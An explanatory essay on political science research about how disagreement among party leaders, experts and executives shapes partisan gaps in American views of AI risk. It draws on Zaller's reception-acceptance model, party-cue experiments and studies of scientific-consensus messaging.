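# How public disagreement among elites shapes partisan views of AI risk

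## What elite disagreement, cues and partisan gaps are

In the United States, politicians, scientists, company leaders and religious figures disagree in public about how dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) is and what the government should do about it. Such disagreements sometimes divide the public by party, as happened with climate change, and some people fear the same will happen with AI. The first question is whether Democrats and Republicans see the danger differently, and more so than before. If they do, the second is whether their leaders' disagreement is the cause.

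By autumn 2026, leaders of the companies building the most advanced AI models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in the Associated Press story *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. President Donald Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

Political scientists call people like these elites, a neutral term for any person or body whose public statements reach many people and carry authority, such as a party leader, a prominent scientist, a company head or a pope. AI risk is the chance of serious harm from AI, including job loss and misuse as well as loss of human control and extinction. People do not always distinguish between these harms. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his first concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then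 brought up the killer robots of the film *Terminator*.

### Three ways for elites to disagree

Political scientists most expect voters to divide when elites disagree along party lines, with most Democratic leaders saying one thing and most Republican leaders another. The standard account comes from John Zaller, a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare summarize its two predictions. When elites agree, support for their position rises with how much people know about politics. When elites disagree, opinion is more polarized among people who know more, because they follow politics and hear what their own side thinks. American opinion on the Vietnam War shifted from the first pattern in 1964 to the second by 1970.

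A party can also split internally. Some Republicans might want limits on AI, for example, while others want none. Such a split would probably spread out opinion among the party's own voters, blurring the line between the parties. In *Mixed Messages*, Gabel and Scheve (2007) tested whether dissent spreads out voter opinion by studying large European parties that officially favored European integration but contained many dissenters. Because dissent and voter opinion can each cause the other, they used differences in how centrally parties choose their candidates to isolate variation in dissent that voters' opinions had not produced. They found that more dissent among party elites spread out opinion among supporters, and that with ordinary levels of dissent, even a pro-European party could lead a substantial share of its own voters to anti-European views.

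The effect of dissent within a party on the partisan gap is hard to predict. In an LSE blog post about his experiment, the political scientist Eric Merkley reported that such dissent mainly moved supporters of the opposing party. If that held for AI, a few Republicans who broke with their party to support regulation would shift Democratic opinion more than Republican opinion, and the gap could even grow. Merkley tested only modest dissent, though, and acknowledged that a deep split might have a different effect.

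Disagreement among scientists or company leaders carries no party label, so by itself it might make Democrats and Republicans alike less sure how large a risk is, without creating a partisan gap. A gap becomes more likely once party leaders take a side in the experts' dispute. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a study of American views on immigration, cites Darmofal's earlier research for the claim that citizens often reject expert opinion "when political elites they favor challenge this opinion".

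In his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller argued that science-minded elites were the source of the ideas that parties spread to voters. Zaller (2012) withdrew that part of the theory in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*. He now thought that interest groups, political intellectuals and perhaps ambitious politicians start new partisan fights. His main example was abortion, where feminists and religious conservatives each worked their way into a party, and each party then gave its voters a position. On that view, a dispute among AI researchers could run for years without dividing the parties, as long as no organized group got a party to take one side.

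### Cues and the size of a gap

A cue is information about where a person or group stands, which people use as a shortcut to their own position. Someone who knows only that the president opposes an AI bill already has a cue. A cue from a party or its leaders is a party cue. If it comes from the side the listener opposes, it is an out-party cue and can push the listener the other way, so Trump's opposition might give a Democrat a reason to like the bill.

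The partisan gap is the share of Democrats who hold a view minus the share of Republicans who hold it, in percentage points:

gap = D − R

In September 2026, for instance, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a gap of 24 points. For two surveys with the same question, the change is

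change in gap = (D2 − D1) − (R2 − R1)

or the movement among Democrats minus the movement among Republicans. The numbers below are invented. They show the share of each party that is worried about AI in three imaginary surveys.

| Imaginary survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 40% | 10 |
| Second | 70% | 50% | 20 |
| Third | 64% | 58% | 6 |

Between the first survey and the second, worry rises by 20 points among Democrats and 10 among Republicans, so the gap widens by 10 points. Headlines about rising concern in both parties and about growing polarization would both be right. Between the second and the third, worry falls from 70 to 64 among Democrats and rises from 50 to 58 among Republicans, so the gap narrows by 14 points even though the parties move in opposite directions.

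Partisan polarization is an increase in the size of the partisan gap over time, regardless of which party is higher. A gap can also change sign. Zaller reprints data from the political scientist Michael Tesler on whether people consider the federal budget deficit an important problem. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say yes in 2007, under the Republican George W. Bush, but less likely in 2011, under the Democrat Barack Obama, though both presidents were running deficits. If a gap goes from +10 to −10, it has changed by 20 points without getting any larger, so it would be odd to call the change polarization, even though it is plainly partisan.

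Small changes in a partisan gap may be sampling error. The poll behind AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) had a margin of error of 2.9 points for its whole sample of 2,140 adults, and the margin for each party is larger because each is only part of that sample. If a poll reaches 700 people from each party by simple random sampling, the margin of error on the gap between the parties is about 5 points, and the margin on a change in the gap between two such polls is about 7. Real polls also weight their samples, which usually makes both margins larger.

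Salience is how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics or vote. It is separate from the partisan gap, because voters can divide sharply over something that few of them care about. Zaller takes this possibility seriously because of research by Gabriel Lenz, who found that partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when choosing whom to vote for. In Zaller's words, "They parrot the party line, but do not vote it." Lenz's cases were few and covered short periods, so a position that partisans at first only repeat may still become firmly held later.

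### Belief, policy and approval

Polls about AI tend to mix three things: whether people believe a risk exists or is serious, whether they support a policy, and whether they approve of how a politician or party is handling the issue. AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with the research organization NORC, asked about all three in September 2026. It found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, which is closer to a belief about danger than to a policy preference. But similar shares of the two parties said keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Among all adults, 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

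People's answers about AI risk and AI policy can differ partly because their support for a policy also depends on what it would cost, whether they trust the government to carry it out, and what they think rival countries would do in the meantime. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents split on whether to accept a slowdown that might leave the country behind. Trump's voters in particular valued keeping the lead. Two people who give the same odds of catastrophe can therefore disagree about a pause because they disagree about China. People may also support the same limits for different reasons, such as fear for jobs or fear of extinction.

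The wording of policy questions can also hide disagreement. Respondents can call human control a high priority without committing to much, and they can agree on that goal while disagreeing about how to achieve it. The disagreement tends to appear when they are asked about regulation. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which compared surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were consistently less supportive than Democrats of government regulation of AI and of policies on unemployment, safety and fairness. There were signs that the gap was shrinking, however, and a majority of the Republicans supported regulation by the second survey.

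Approval is the least informative of the three about AI itself. A president's supporters tend to approve of what the president does on any issue, so a partisan gap in approval of Trump's AI policy might only reflect the gap in approval of Trump. Trust in one's own party to handle AI is a better sign of whether AI has become a partisan issue, and so far many people lack that trust. Ortutay and Sanders reported that only about half of the Democrats and half of the Republicans thought their own party was better equipped to handle AI, and that roughly three in ten of each said neither party was.

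### What would show that elites caused a gap

A partisan gap that matches a disagreement among party leaders does not by itself show that the leaders produced it. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports a survey in Germany and the United States in which supporters of the German Green Party and of the US Democrats were more likely than other respondents to favor all four forms of AI moderation in the survey, including measures for safety and against bias. The paper calls this consistent with party cues and suggests that signals from leaders help to structure opinion. They may well do so, but the same result would appear if people who already wanted such measures were drawn to those parties, or if the leaders were following their voters.

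Zaller concedes the same about his own data. A survey from a single date is consistent with several causes, and well-informed partisans may be reasoning from their values. There is also some direct evidence that the public can divide when elites do not. The Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* describes a working paper in which Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff start from foreign policy issues on which elites are united and the public is not. They argue that people may lack information but do not lack principles. Voters also influence leaders. President John F. Kennedy told a journalist in 1963 that the United States had no chance of staying in Vietnam, but that he could not give it up to the Communists and then win re-election. A leader in that position gives a cue that partly reflects a guess about the voters, so their later agreement with it is weaker evidence of the leader's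 influence than it seems.

Timing helps to tell these apart. If leaders cause a gap, opinion should move after they speak, and mainly among their own supporters (or, for an out-party cue, among their opponents). A sudden reversal by a leader is the most useful case, because values do not change that quickly. In late summer 1971, President Richard Nixon, a Republican, announced wage and price controls, reversing his administration's policy, while a Columbia University survey of political activists happened to be under way. According to *The mainstream and polarization effects*, a chapter of Zaller's 1992 book, support for controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% almost at once. This brought them closer to the position of Democratic activists, who already tended to favor controls and hardly moved. The general public shifted by about 10 points. Commentators across the political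 spectrum had praised the decision, so this is evidence of what a leader can do with little opposition.

Before-and-after polls can mislead because people can change parties instead of changing their minds. Zaller discusses a study by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels in which the correlation between party and abortion attitudes rose from 0.07 in 1982 to 0.22 in 1997, and from 0.04 to 0.36 among the best informed. Part of that rise came from people who left a party because they disliked its position. Researchers can distinguish the two kinds of change by surveying the same people repeatedly. In *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) surveyed a panel of Danes five times around two sudden party reversals on welfare policy. They concluded that party elites can, at least under some conditions, directly shape how citizens form opinions.

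Another check is whether the gap is widest among people who follow the news. It should be if leaders caused it, because a cue works only on people who receive it, and it was with Tesler's reversal on the budget deficit. On its own this is fairly weak evidence, because attentive people are also better at working out what their values imply. Zaller answers this objection with the Vietnam War. Between 1964 and 1966, moderately informed liberals became more supportive of the war while highly informed liberals turned against it. Private reasoning does not easily explain why people with similar values would move in opposite directions. The split makes more sense if the louder pro-war message reached both groups and the newer antiwar message reached only those who followed politics most closely.

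The cleanest test is a survey experiment, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to groups that get different texts or questions within the same survey. Because chance alone decides who sees which version, a difference in the groups' answers that is larger than sampling error measures the effect of the version.

To test a party cue, researchers might describe an AI bill to all respondents and tell only half of them that the president opposes it. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* describes a 2019 study by Barber and Pope in which reading a party leader's position moved partisans toward it, whether it was liberal or conservative. The merits of the policies can't easily explain movement in both directions.

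Such results may not carry over fully to ordinary life. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, found that information about a policy weakens the influence of party cues, so experiments that offer little besides a cue probably exaggerate that influence. Skytte, in *The effect of real-news party cues*, showed 12,177 Americans real news articles about political proposals, drawn from a set of 70, with or without their original party cues, and found that the cues had mostly modest effects. These effects also fade. In *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, about half of the original effect remained after three days.

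An experiment can also underestimate the effect of party cues. Respondents who already know where the parties stand may not change their views when a survey tells them again. A small effect in an experiment on AI could therefore mean either that party cues are weak or that most respondents had already heard them.

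## How people take positions from party leaders

A politician's statement about AI can change people's minds only if they hear it and are willing to accept it. Earlier researchers had already split opinion change into these two steps, reception and acceptance. Zaller (1991), in *Information, Values, and Opinion*, extended the idea to citizens who hear two opposing messages at once, and he built his 1992 book around the same idea.

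### Reception and acceptance

The more people engage with an issue, the more likely they are to come across and understand messages about it, according to *John Zaller's RAS Model* (Masaryk University). Whether they accept a message depends on whether it fits their political leanings, but they can reject it for clashing with those leanings only if they know enough to notice the clash. A Democrat who doesn't know that Republicans wrote an AI bill may find the case for it sensible.

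Put together:

chance of opinion change = chance of reception × chance of acceptance once received

The numbers below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that everyone accepts 60% of the messages they hear from their own side, and that people who follow politics closely hear more messages and are better at spotting and rejecting those from the other side.

| Attention to politics | Reception | Acceptance, own side | Acceptance, other side | Change from own side's message | Change from other side's message | Difference |
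|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

People who pay little attention respond about equally to both sides, mostly because they hear so little from either. Highly attentive people are six times as likely to follow their own side as the other. The other side has the most success with moderately attentive people, who hear a fair amount and are not very good at resisting its messages.

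Suppose nobody has an opinion yet on a law requiring safety tests for AI models, and the leaders of both parties endorse it. Democrats and Republicans each hear the endorsement from their own side, so support rises with attention equally in both parties, from 12% among the least attentive to 30% in the middle and 54% among the most attentive.

Suppose Democratic leaders endorse the law and Republican leaders oppose it equally loudly. Someone who accepts only one message takes that side, and someone who accepts both or neither stays undecided. If accepting one message doesn't affect the chance of accepting the other, the share of highly attentive Democrats who support the law is 0.54 × (1 − 0.09), or 49%. Among highly attentive Republicans it is 0.09 × (1 − 0.54), or 4%, so the gap is 45 points. The gap is 15 points in the middle group and 2 among the least attentive, as the last column of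 the table shows. The cross terms cancel, so the gap always equals the difference between the chances of accepting each message.

Messages are rarely equally loud. Suppose the other side's message is as loud as before, but a person's own side has only just begun to speak and reaches 10% of the middle group and 50% of the most attentive. The other side now wins in the middle group, 0.15 to 0.06, while a person's own side wins among the most attentive, 0.30 to 0.09. This reproduces the split among liberals over the Vietnam War. But the model can fit a great many patterns after the fact if one can freely choose how loud each message is, so it is much easier to test when someone has measured how loud the messages were.

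In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, Zaller argued that people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues and instead put an answer together when someone asks, using whatever ideas come most readily to mind. The multiplication leaves this out, because it treats an opinion as changing once and staying changed. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe putting the answer together as averaging across the considerations a person can recall at that moment. This is the "sample" step in what political scientists call the Receive-Accept-Sample model. On this account, accepting a leader's message adds one consideration to those a person already holds, and recent considerations come to mind more easily. It would therefore make sense for the effect of a cue to fade within days, as it did in the panel experiment on persistence.

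Inattentive people might still pick up cues secondhand, from friends who follow the news. Santoro, Assaf and colleagues tested this in *Exploring the direct and indirect effects of elite influence on public opinion* (2021) with 358 members of 30 student groups at an American university. Each student read arguments for either government or private investment in space, a subject few of them had strong views on, and could see how three chosen friends had answered the survey. Reading the arguments shifted students' views somewhat, although most moved little, and the arguments their friends had read had no detectable effect on them. Seeing a friend's survey answers is not much like discussing the subject in person, so this is only weak evidence that cues do not spread between friends.

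### What happens when everyone hears the cue

*Party Over Policy* (2003) describes the best-known experiment on party cues, which found very large effects. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students, most of them firm partisans, and gave them a made-up newspaper report about a state welfare program. Half read about a program more generous than any in the country, with almost $800 a month for a family with one child. The others read about one harsher than any in the country, with $250 a month and a lifetime limit of a year and a half. Cohen also varied which party supported the program. In the report, either 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, or the reverse.

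On a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favor), liberals rated the program 5.5 on average if Democrats supported it and 3.2 if Democrats opposed it. Conservatives rated it 5.5 if Republicans supported it and 2.7 if they did not. Once students knew where the parties stood, liberals no longer preferred the generous program and conservatives no longer preferred the harsh one. The highest average in the experiment, 6.1, came from conservatives rating the generous program with Republican backing.

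The content of a proposal did matter to students who weren't told where the parties stood. In a second study, of 54 liberals, these students preferred the generous program to the harsh one, 4.8 to 3.3. Those who read that Democrats backed the harsh program, or that Republicans backed the generous one, had the opposite preference, 5.0 to 3.2. Students in both studies denied that their party had influenced them much, and credited the details of the proposal and their own philosophy of government.

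The effects are probably weaker elsewhere. Cohen's samples were small, he chose students for their partisanship, and the parties in his reports were almost unanimous. The reports also quoted politicians' arguments, which may have influenced some students. When he removed the quotations and gave 29 liberals only the percentages, those who read that Democrats opposed the generous program rated it 4.1 on average, compared with 5.2 among those who saw no party positions. This effect is smaller but still clear, and it is a fairer estimate of the effect of party positions alone.

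Donald Trump later made a more natural test possible because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used his actual statements as cues. The people most likely to follow him in either direction were strong Republicans, those who approved of Trump, those who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. The result for conservatives is striking because someone who holds conservative principles should resist a liberal policy whoever proposes it. According to *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope also found that Barack Obama's positions influenced Democrats, but less strongly. Some of the effect may therefore be particular to Trump.

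The result for people who knew little about politics is more compatible than it first appears with Zaller, who expected the widest gaps among the well informed. In an experiment, every respondent receives the cue, including those who would never have heard it in ordinary life, and a party label tells them whose message it is. Well-informed respondents may already know the leader's position, so they learn less from the cue. Less attentive people could therefore be the most willing to follow a leader when they hear the cue, but the least likely to do so in ordinary life because they rarely hear it. If that is right, a dispute over AI confined to congressional hearings would mainly divide people who follow politics, while a presidential campaign about AI could divide many more. The evidence on knowledge is not entirely consistent, however. In Cohen's second study, students who rated themselves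 knowledgeable about welfare followed their party as readily as the rest.

### Loyalty or information

Following a party can be reasonable. If a Republican has no time to read an AI bill but trusts Republican leaders to want roughly what she wants, their opposition is evidence that she would oppose it too. Loyalty alone could produce the same shift in survey responses, and it is hard to tell the two explanations apart.

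Cohen's later studies do not settle whether people adopt their party's position out of loyalty or because they draw sensible conclusions from it. Students who saw party positions said they had read the report just as closely as the others and remembered almost the same number of details, so they had not simply skipped the report and relied on the party label. His fourth study traced the effect to changes in what people assumed the policy would do and which values they thought were at stake. A loyal partisan might talk himself into those assumptions, but a sensible person who knew only that his party liked a welfare program might make them too.

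A better test of whether people use party cues to fill gaps in their knowledge is to tell them more about the policy, which should make the cues matter less. An LSE (2019) blog post reports such a test, using a choice between a sales tax and an income tax. Democrats were willing to support whichever tax their party backed, until they learned that sales taxes fall more heavily on people with low incomes. Party cues also had less influence when people could easily see a policy's ideological meaning for themselves. Tappin and McKay found similar results in two large experiments, and also found that encouraging people to think harder did not weaken party cues. That makes laziness less likely to be the main reason people follow their party, and they seem instead to lack information.

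Party loyalty could still explain some of this evidence. *Policy over party* (2026), the NOMIS Foundation's summary of the research, raises the possibility that people use policy details to work out what their own group would think. A Democrat who learns that a tax hits the poor might oppose it because it seems unfair, or because Democrats are supposed to dislike such policies.

Arguments also persuade people when their party's leader disagrees. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand tested this in 2023 with 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some respondents also saw that their party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position. The leaders' positions often moved people more than the arguments did. But the arguments were about as persuasive whether or not people saw their leader's position, which suggests that people added the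 two together instead of dismissing arguments their leader opposed.

Zaller accepts that people can think for themselves but doubts that they often do so in politics. He points to a 2008 survey of registered voters. Among the best-informed quarter, 73% of those who did not favor raising taxes on high incomes wanted to limit abortion, compared with 16% of those who favored it. Views on taxes have no obvious logical connection to views on abortion, but the pattern would make sense if people picked up both from the same leaders. Experiments in which people do think for themselves could be compatible with Zaller's view, since an experiment can present an argument to someone who would otherwise have heard only the party line.

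### Why some issues are easier to move than others

The effect of party cues varies by issue. In *Estimating the Between-Issue Variation in Party Elite Cue Effects* (2023), Tappin combined earlier data with a new experiment covering 34 American policy issues. He estimated that the choice of issues accounted for between a third and two-thirds of the variation in results between studies. An experiment on a single AI bill would therefore provide little evidence of how party cues work on AI in general. The effect seems to depend partly on how much people care about an issue. In the follow-up to Barber and Pope's research, cues moved people less on issues they cared about.

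Existing division between the parties may matter more. Guisinger and Saunders ran nine experiments inside a 2012 survey of about 2,000 Americans for *Mapping the Boundaries of Elite Cues* (2017). On each issue, they gave a control group only basic background and told three other groups what many experts recommended. All three groups heard the same recommendation, but one heard it attributed to experts with no party label, one to Democratic experts and one to Republican experts.

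On issues where few people held the experts' view and the parties were not far apart, expert advice shifted opinion with almost any party label. The clearest case is economists' advice against retaliating over China's management of its currency. Of Republicans who did not see any advice, 68% gave an answer that contradicted the economists' view. That figure fell by 21 points when the advice came from unlabelled experts, 24 points when it came from Democratic experts and 25 points when it came from Republican ones. The pattern was similar for increased use of the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes, on which most people had no opinion. Republican support rose by 23 points with advice from unlabelled or Democratic experts and by 34 points with advice from Republican ones.

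The two issues that already divided the parties most were airstrikes on Iran's nuclear program and cap and trade, a system that limits greenhouse gas emissions by making companies hold tradable permits for them. Experts with no party label had no clear effect on opinion about either issue, and only experts labelled as Republican moved it.

Guisinger and Saunders could not assign polarization to issues at random, and Iran and China's currency differ in many other ways. An earlier experiment by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) helps address this problem because it varied how polarized the parties were within the same issues, oil drilling and immigration. Guisinger and Saunders report that opinion moved toward the stronger argument when polarization was low. When it was high, party endorsements outweighed the arguments and pushed Democrats and Republicans further apart.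 Druckman and his colleagues had chosen issues on which people's views were unsettled, which probably made both effects easier to find. Still, the two studies' results agree even though their designs are quite different.

If the same holds for AI, a warning about it could persuade people in both parties, almost regardless of who gives it, while the parties' positions remain close. The same warning might do little once AI has become a party issue. Guisinger and Saunders recognize a tradeoff, however, because drawing attention to an issue may be what makes it partisan.

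### Cues from the other party

People can also learn from party leaders what to oppose. When a leader they distrust endorses a policy, they may suspect that it serves the leader's interests, or they may not want to be on the leader's side. Either reaction makes them less likely to support the policy.

In *Polarizing Cues* (2012), Stephen Nicholson reported survey experiments from around the 2008 presidential election. Endorsements from John McCain and Barack Obama did not persuade their own supporters, but they did push supporters of the other party away. George W. Bush's endorsement likewise pushed Democrats away without moving Republicans. Named politicians had this effect more than party labels did. Guisinger and Saunders describe a similar result from Berinsky, who asked Americans in 2006 about a hypothetical military intervention in South Korea. Democrats turned against it when Republicans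 supported it, but support from Democratic leaders did not win them over.

These results are hard to reconcile with the studies by Cohen and by Barber and Pope, in which students and Republicans, respectively, clearly followed their own side. One possible explanation is that supporters of a well-known leader already hold or can guess that leader's positions, so they learn nothing new from an endorsement. The endorsement may still give opponents a reason to react.

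A backlash can narrow the gap between the parties, as it did with cap and trade. In the control group, 58% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans supported the policy, a gap of 40 points. When Republican experts recommended it, support rose by 11 points among Republicans and fell by 11 among Democrats. Guisinger and Saunders treat this as a backlash, but because Democrats had started higher, the gap shrank to 18 points. Total support barely changed. A Republican leader who endorsed strict AI rules could likewise win over some Republicans and make some Democrats suspicious, and anyone looking only at the partisan gap would see what looked like growing agreement.

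People in these experiments did not usually react against the other party. On China's currency and the World Trade Organization, Republicans moved toward the Democratic experts. Republican support for cap and trade did not change, though that is where one might most expect a reaction against Democratic experts. The Democrats' reaction surprised Guisinger and Saunders because Democrats were turning against a policy that their own party favored. Out-party cues seem to repel people mainly on issues that are already partisan, and even then not reliably.

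News about political division may itself act as a cue. *Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes* (2017) argues that stories about a deeply divided public lead people to moderate their own positions, because they dislike the division, but also to dislike the other party more. Joshua Robison and Kevin Mullinix (2016) found that when a news story criticized polarization among politicians, partisans thought better of the other party's argument and were more supportive of bipartisanship, but followed their own party's endorsements as much as before. Journalists who criticize a partisan fight over AI might therefore make readers more civil about it without bringing their positions closer together.

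### When members of a party break ranks

Students of both ideologies favored a welfare program more when it was supported by the party they would not expect, a result Cohen had not predicted. With Republican support, the generous program averaged 4.9 and the harsh one 3.7. With Democratic support, the harsh program averaged 4.6 and the generous one 3.9, a difference that could be chance. People may give more credit to politicians who argue against their party's usual position, or they may just like moderates. A Republican who demands strict AI rules might benefit in the same way, but Cohen's students read about nearly united parties, and a lone dissenter is a much weaker sign of where the party stands.

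Visible splits within both parties can also change how party loyalty shapes people's opinions. In *The Influence of Partisan Motivated Reasoning on Public Opinion* (2014), Bolsen, Druckman and Cook ran an experiment on support for an energy law. Partisan reasoning changed when the law had some supporters in each party, but not when the parties backed it by consensus. It also changed when people were asked to form an accurate opinion. When a law has only some supporters in each party, partisans have no clear party position to follow, which might lead them to judge the law on its merits.

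People who share a party usually agree, so it is difficult to separate a person's party from their opinions. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used a chatbot to separate them. They asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose a political issue and state their position on it. Each participant then had a short conversation with a chatbot that spoke as a member of their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers assigned the chatbot's party and opinion separately, so some people talked to a fellow partisan who disagreed and others to an opponent who agreed.

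Both kinds of surprise reduced affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other. The gap averaged 47.5 points before the conversations. Compared with talking to a fellow partisan who agreed, talking to one who disagreed reduced it by 3.1 points, and talking to an opponent who agreed reduced it by 5.3. After a fellow partisan disagreed, people felt somewhat colder toward their own party and saw themselves as further from it on the issue. After an opponent agreed, they mostly felt warmer toward the other party.

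Participants' own positions did not change. This matters for AI because the partisan gap is a gap in positions, and this evidence suggests that encountering a dissenter changes what people think of a party before it changes what they think of the issue. Most of the effects were also short-lived. In a follow-up with 1,627 of the participants at least four weeks later, the only remaining effect was that people who had encountered disagreement within their own party still saw more distance between themselves and its members. People who no longer assume that their party agrees with them might be slower to take its next cue, but the experiment did not test this.

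Kim and colleagues studied how people react to a surprising conversation with a chatbot posing as an ordinary voter, but a dissenting party leader offers authority as well as surprise. Studies by Merkley and by Gabel and Scheve did examine dissent among politicians, but their results differ on whose supporters it influences. It is therefore hard to tell from these studies whether a few Republican dissenters on AI would narrow the partisan gap, but there is little reason to expect a large or lasting effect from dissent that people hear only once.

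### Who leads whom

Short experiments can show that cues are able to change opinions, but showing that leaders do this in real politics takes evidence like the Danish reversals that Slothuus and Bisgaard studied. When the parties switched sides on welfare, their supporters' opinions changed immediately and substantially, even where the new position went against what those supporters had thought before. This makes it difficult to argue that the parties were just following their voters. The change is also harder to dismiss as an effect of asking a question straight after a cue, because supporters heard the news in the ordinary way, along with everything else that politicians and journalists said about it.

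Denmark has several parties, though, and these were prominent welfare issues on which leaders had clearly broken with their earlier positions. Leaders usually change position more cautiously. Zaller now thinks they follow public opinion more often than he allowed in 1992. This includes what he calls latent opinion, which polls may miss but which could appear at an election. Kennedy was guessing at latent opinion when he worried about what voters would do if he lost Vietnam.

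Some opinions barely respond to leaders. Zaller's examples from American history are racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes, which politicians have often chosen to work around. Guisinger and Saunders found a milder case in Syria. Support for military intervention was low in both parties, and expert advice changed it much less than it changed views on China's currency. They repeated the experiment during the chemical weapons crisis of August 2013, and the effects were close to zero whoever gave the advice. They suspect that Americans of both parties were tired of war after Iraq and Afghanistan. Fear of losing one's job to AI could be similarly hard to change, in which case leaders of both parties would have to accommodate it.

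In Zaller's revised account, the interest groups that start partisan fights also limit what party leaders can offer voters. The party looks for positions that these groups can accept and that will attract particular blocs of voters, and it has no special reason to adopt whatever the average voter wants.

According to Zaller, many people join a party over one or two concerns and accept the rest of its program in exchange for allies. A man who votes Republican over abortion may tell a pollster that he opposes new rules for AI because he has heard that Republicans do, even if he doesn't care much either way. His answer would count as much toward the partisan gap as a firmly held view, though he might give the opposite answer a year later if the party changed its position.

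## How disagreement among experts affects belief in a risk

The public doesn't associate most AI researchers with a political party, so people can't judge a researcher's warning by party. They can instead judge it by how many other experts agree. Psychologists have studied this shortcut mainly with climate change, on which scientists agree almost unanimously but much of the public underestimates that agreement.

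### The gateway belief model

The psychologist Sander van der Linden and his colleagues set out the standard account of how expert agreement affects belief in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015). In this account, people who raise their estimate of scientific agreement after learning that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change become more convinced that it is real and human-caused, and more worried about it. Their belief and worry then make them more supportive of public action. The step from agreement to belief relies on a rule of thumb that *The gateway (mis)belief model* (2025) calls "consensus implies correctness".

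Van der Linden and his colleagues tested this chain on 1,104 Americans. People who read about the consensus raised their estimates of it and became more convinced and more worried, and those changes were associated with more support for public action. But the researchers randomized only who read the message, not whose beliefs then changed, so the last link is a correlation. Something else, such as general trust in scientists, might explain why the same people changed their answers to several questions at once.

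A much larger test, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), had 10,527 participants. Before reading anything, they underestimated the level of agreement by 12 points on average. Some then read the 97% message, and others read a control message. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The last column roughly converts d to a percentage, assuming the answers follow a bell curve, and would be 50% if the message had no effect.

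| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message (d) | Share of its readers above the control group's average |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived agreement among scientists | 0.47 | 68% |
| Belief in climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 | 52% to 54% |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52% |
| Support for public action | no direct effect | about 50% |

Earlier experiments, mostly American, had similar results. The 2024 paper cites two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. In these, consensus messages had an effect of 0.56 on perceived agreement but only 0.09 to 0.12 on belief and worry. One of the meta-analyses, which also covered other kinds of climate message, found no effect on support for public action.

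Critics take results like these as evidence that perceived agreement among experts has almost no effect on support. A defender could answer that support comes last in the chain, so the effect on it should be the smallest and the hardest to detect. In the 27-country test, beliefs moved between 13% and 21% as much as perceived agreement did. If support moved by the same fraction of the change in belief, the effect on it would be about 0.01 or 0.02, well within the experiment's margin of error of roughly 0.05. The experiment can't rule out an effect that small, but such an effect would hardly matter in politics.

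News of expert agreement doesn't seem to widen partisan gaps. In the 27-country test, it corrected misperceptions most among people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists, who held the largest misperceptions to begin with. That sample was far from typical, since 68% of participants had a university degree and only 362 were American. Individual studies have found weaker, similar, stronger and even reversed effects among conservatives, but the most recent meta-analyses found no difference by ideology.

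### What people infer from a debate between experts

Journalists covering a scientific dispute often quote one person from each side. If 97 scientists agree and 3 do not, an audience that hears one from each group might reasonably conclude that the field is divided. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018) cites an experiment in which news reports that gave skeptics disproportionate space lowered people's estimates of agreement among scientists. Material from skeptical organizations and a video alleging a climate conspiracy had the same effect in other experiments.

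People may misjudge how much experts agree even when they are given the true numbers. In a 2016 study of economic questions, the psychologist Derek Koehler showed people a tally of what a panel of economists thought. Those who also read comments from economists on both sides saw less difference between questions on which the economists mostly agreed and questions on which they did not. Van der Linden and his colleagues cite research in which even a little perceived dissent weakened public support, which helps explain why organized efforts to cast doubt on climate science needed only a few experts.

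Disagreement also tends to reduce trust in scientists somewhat. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed experiments on scientific uncertainty in 2020 and found that people usually tolerate technical uncertainty, such as a margin of error. Visible disagreement among experts was the type of uncertainty that most consistently had harmful effects.

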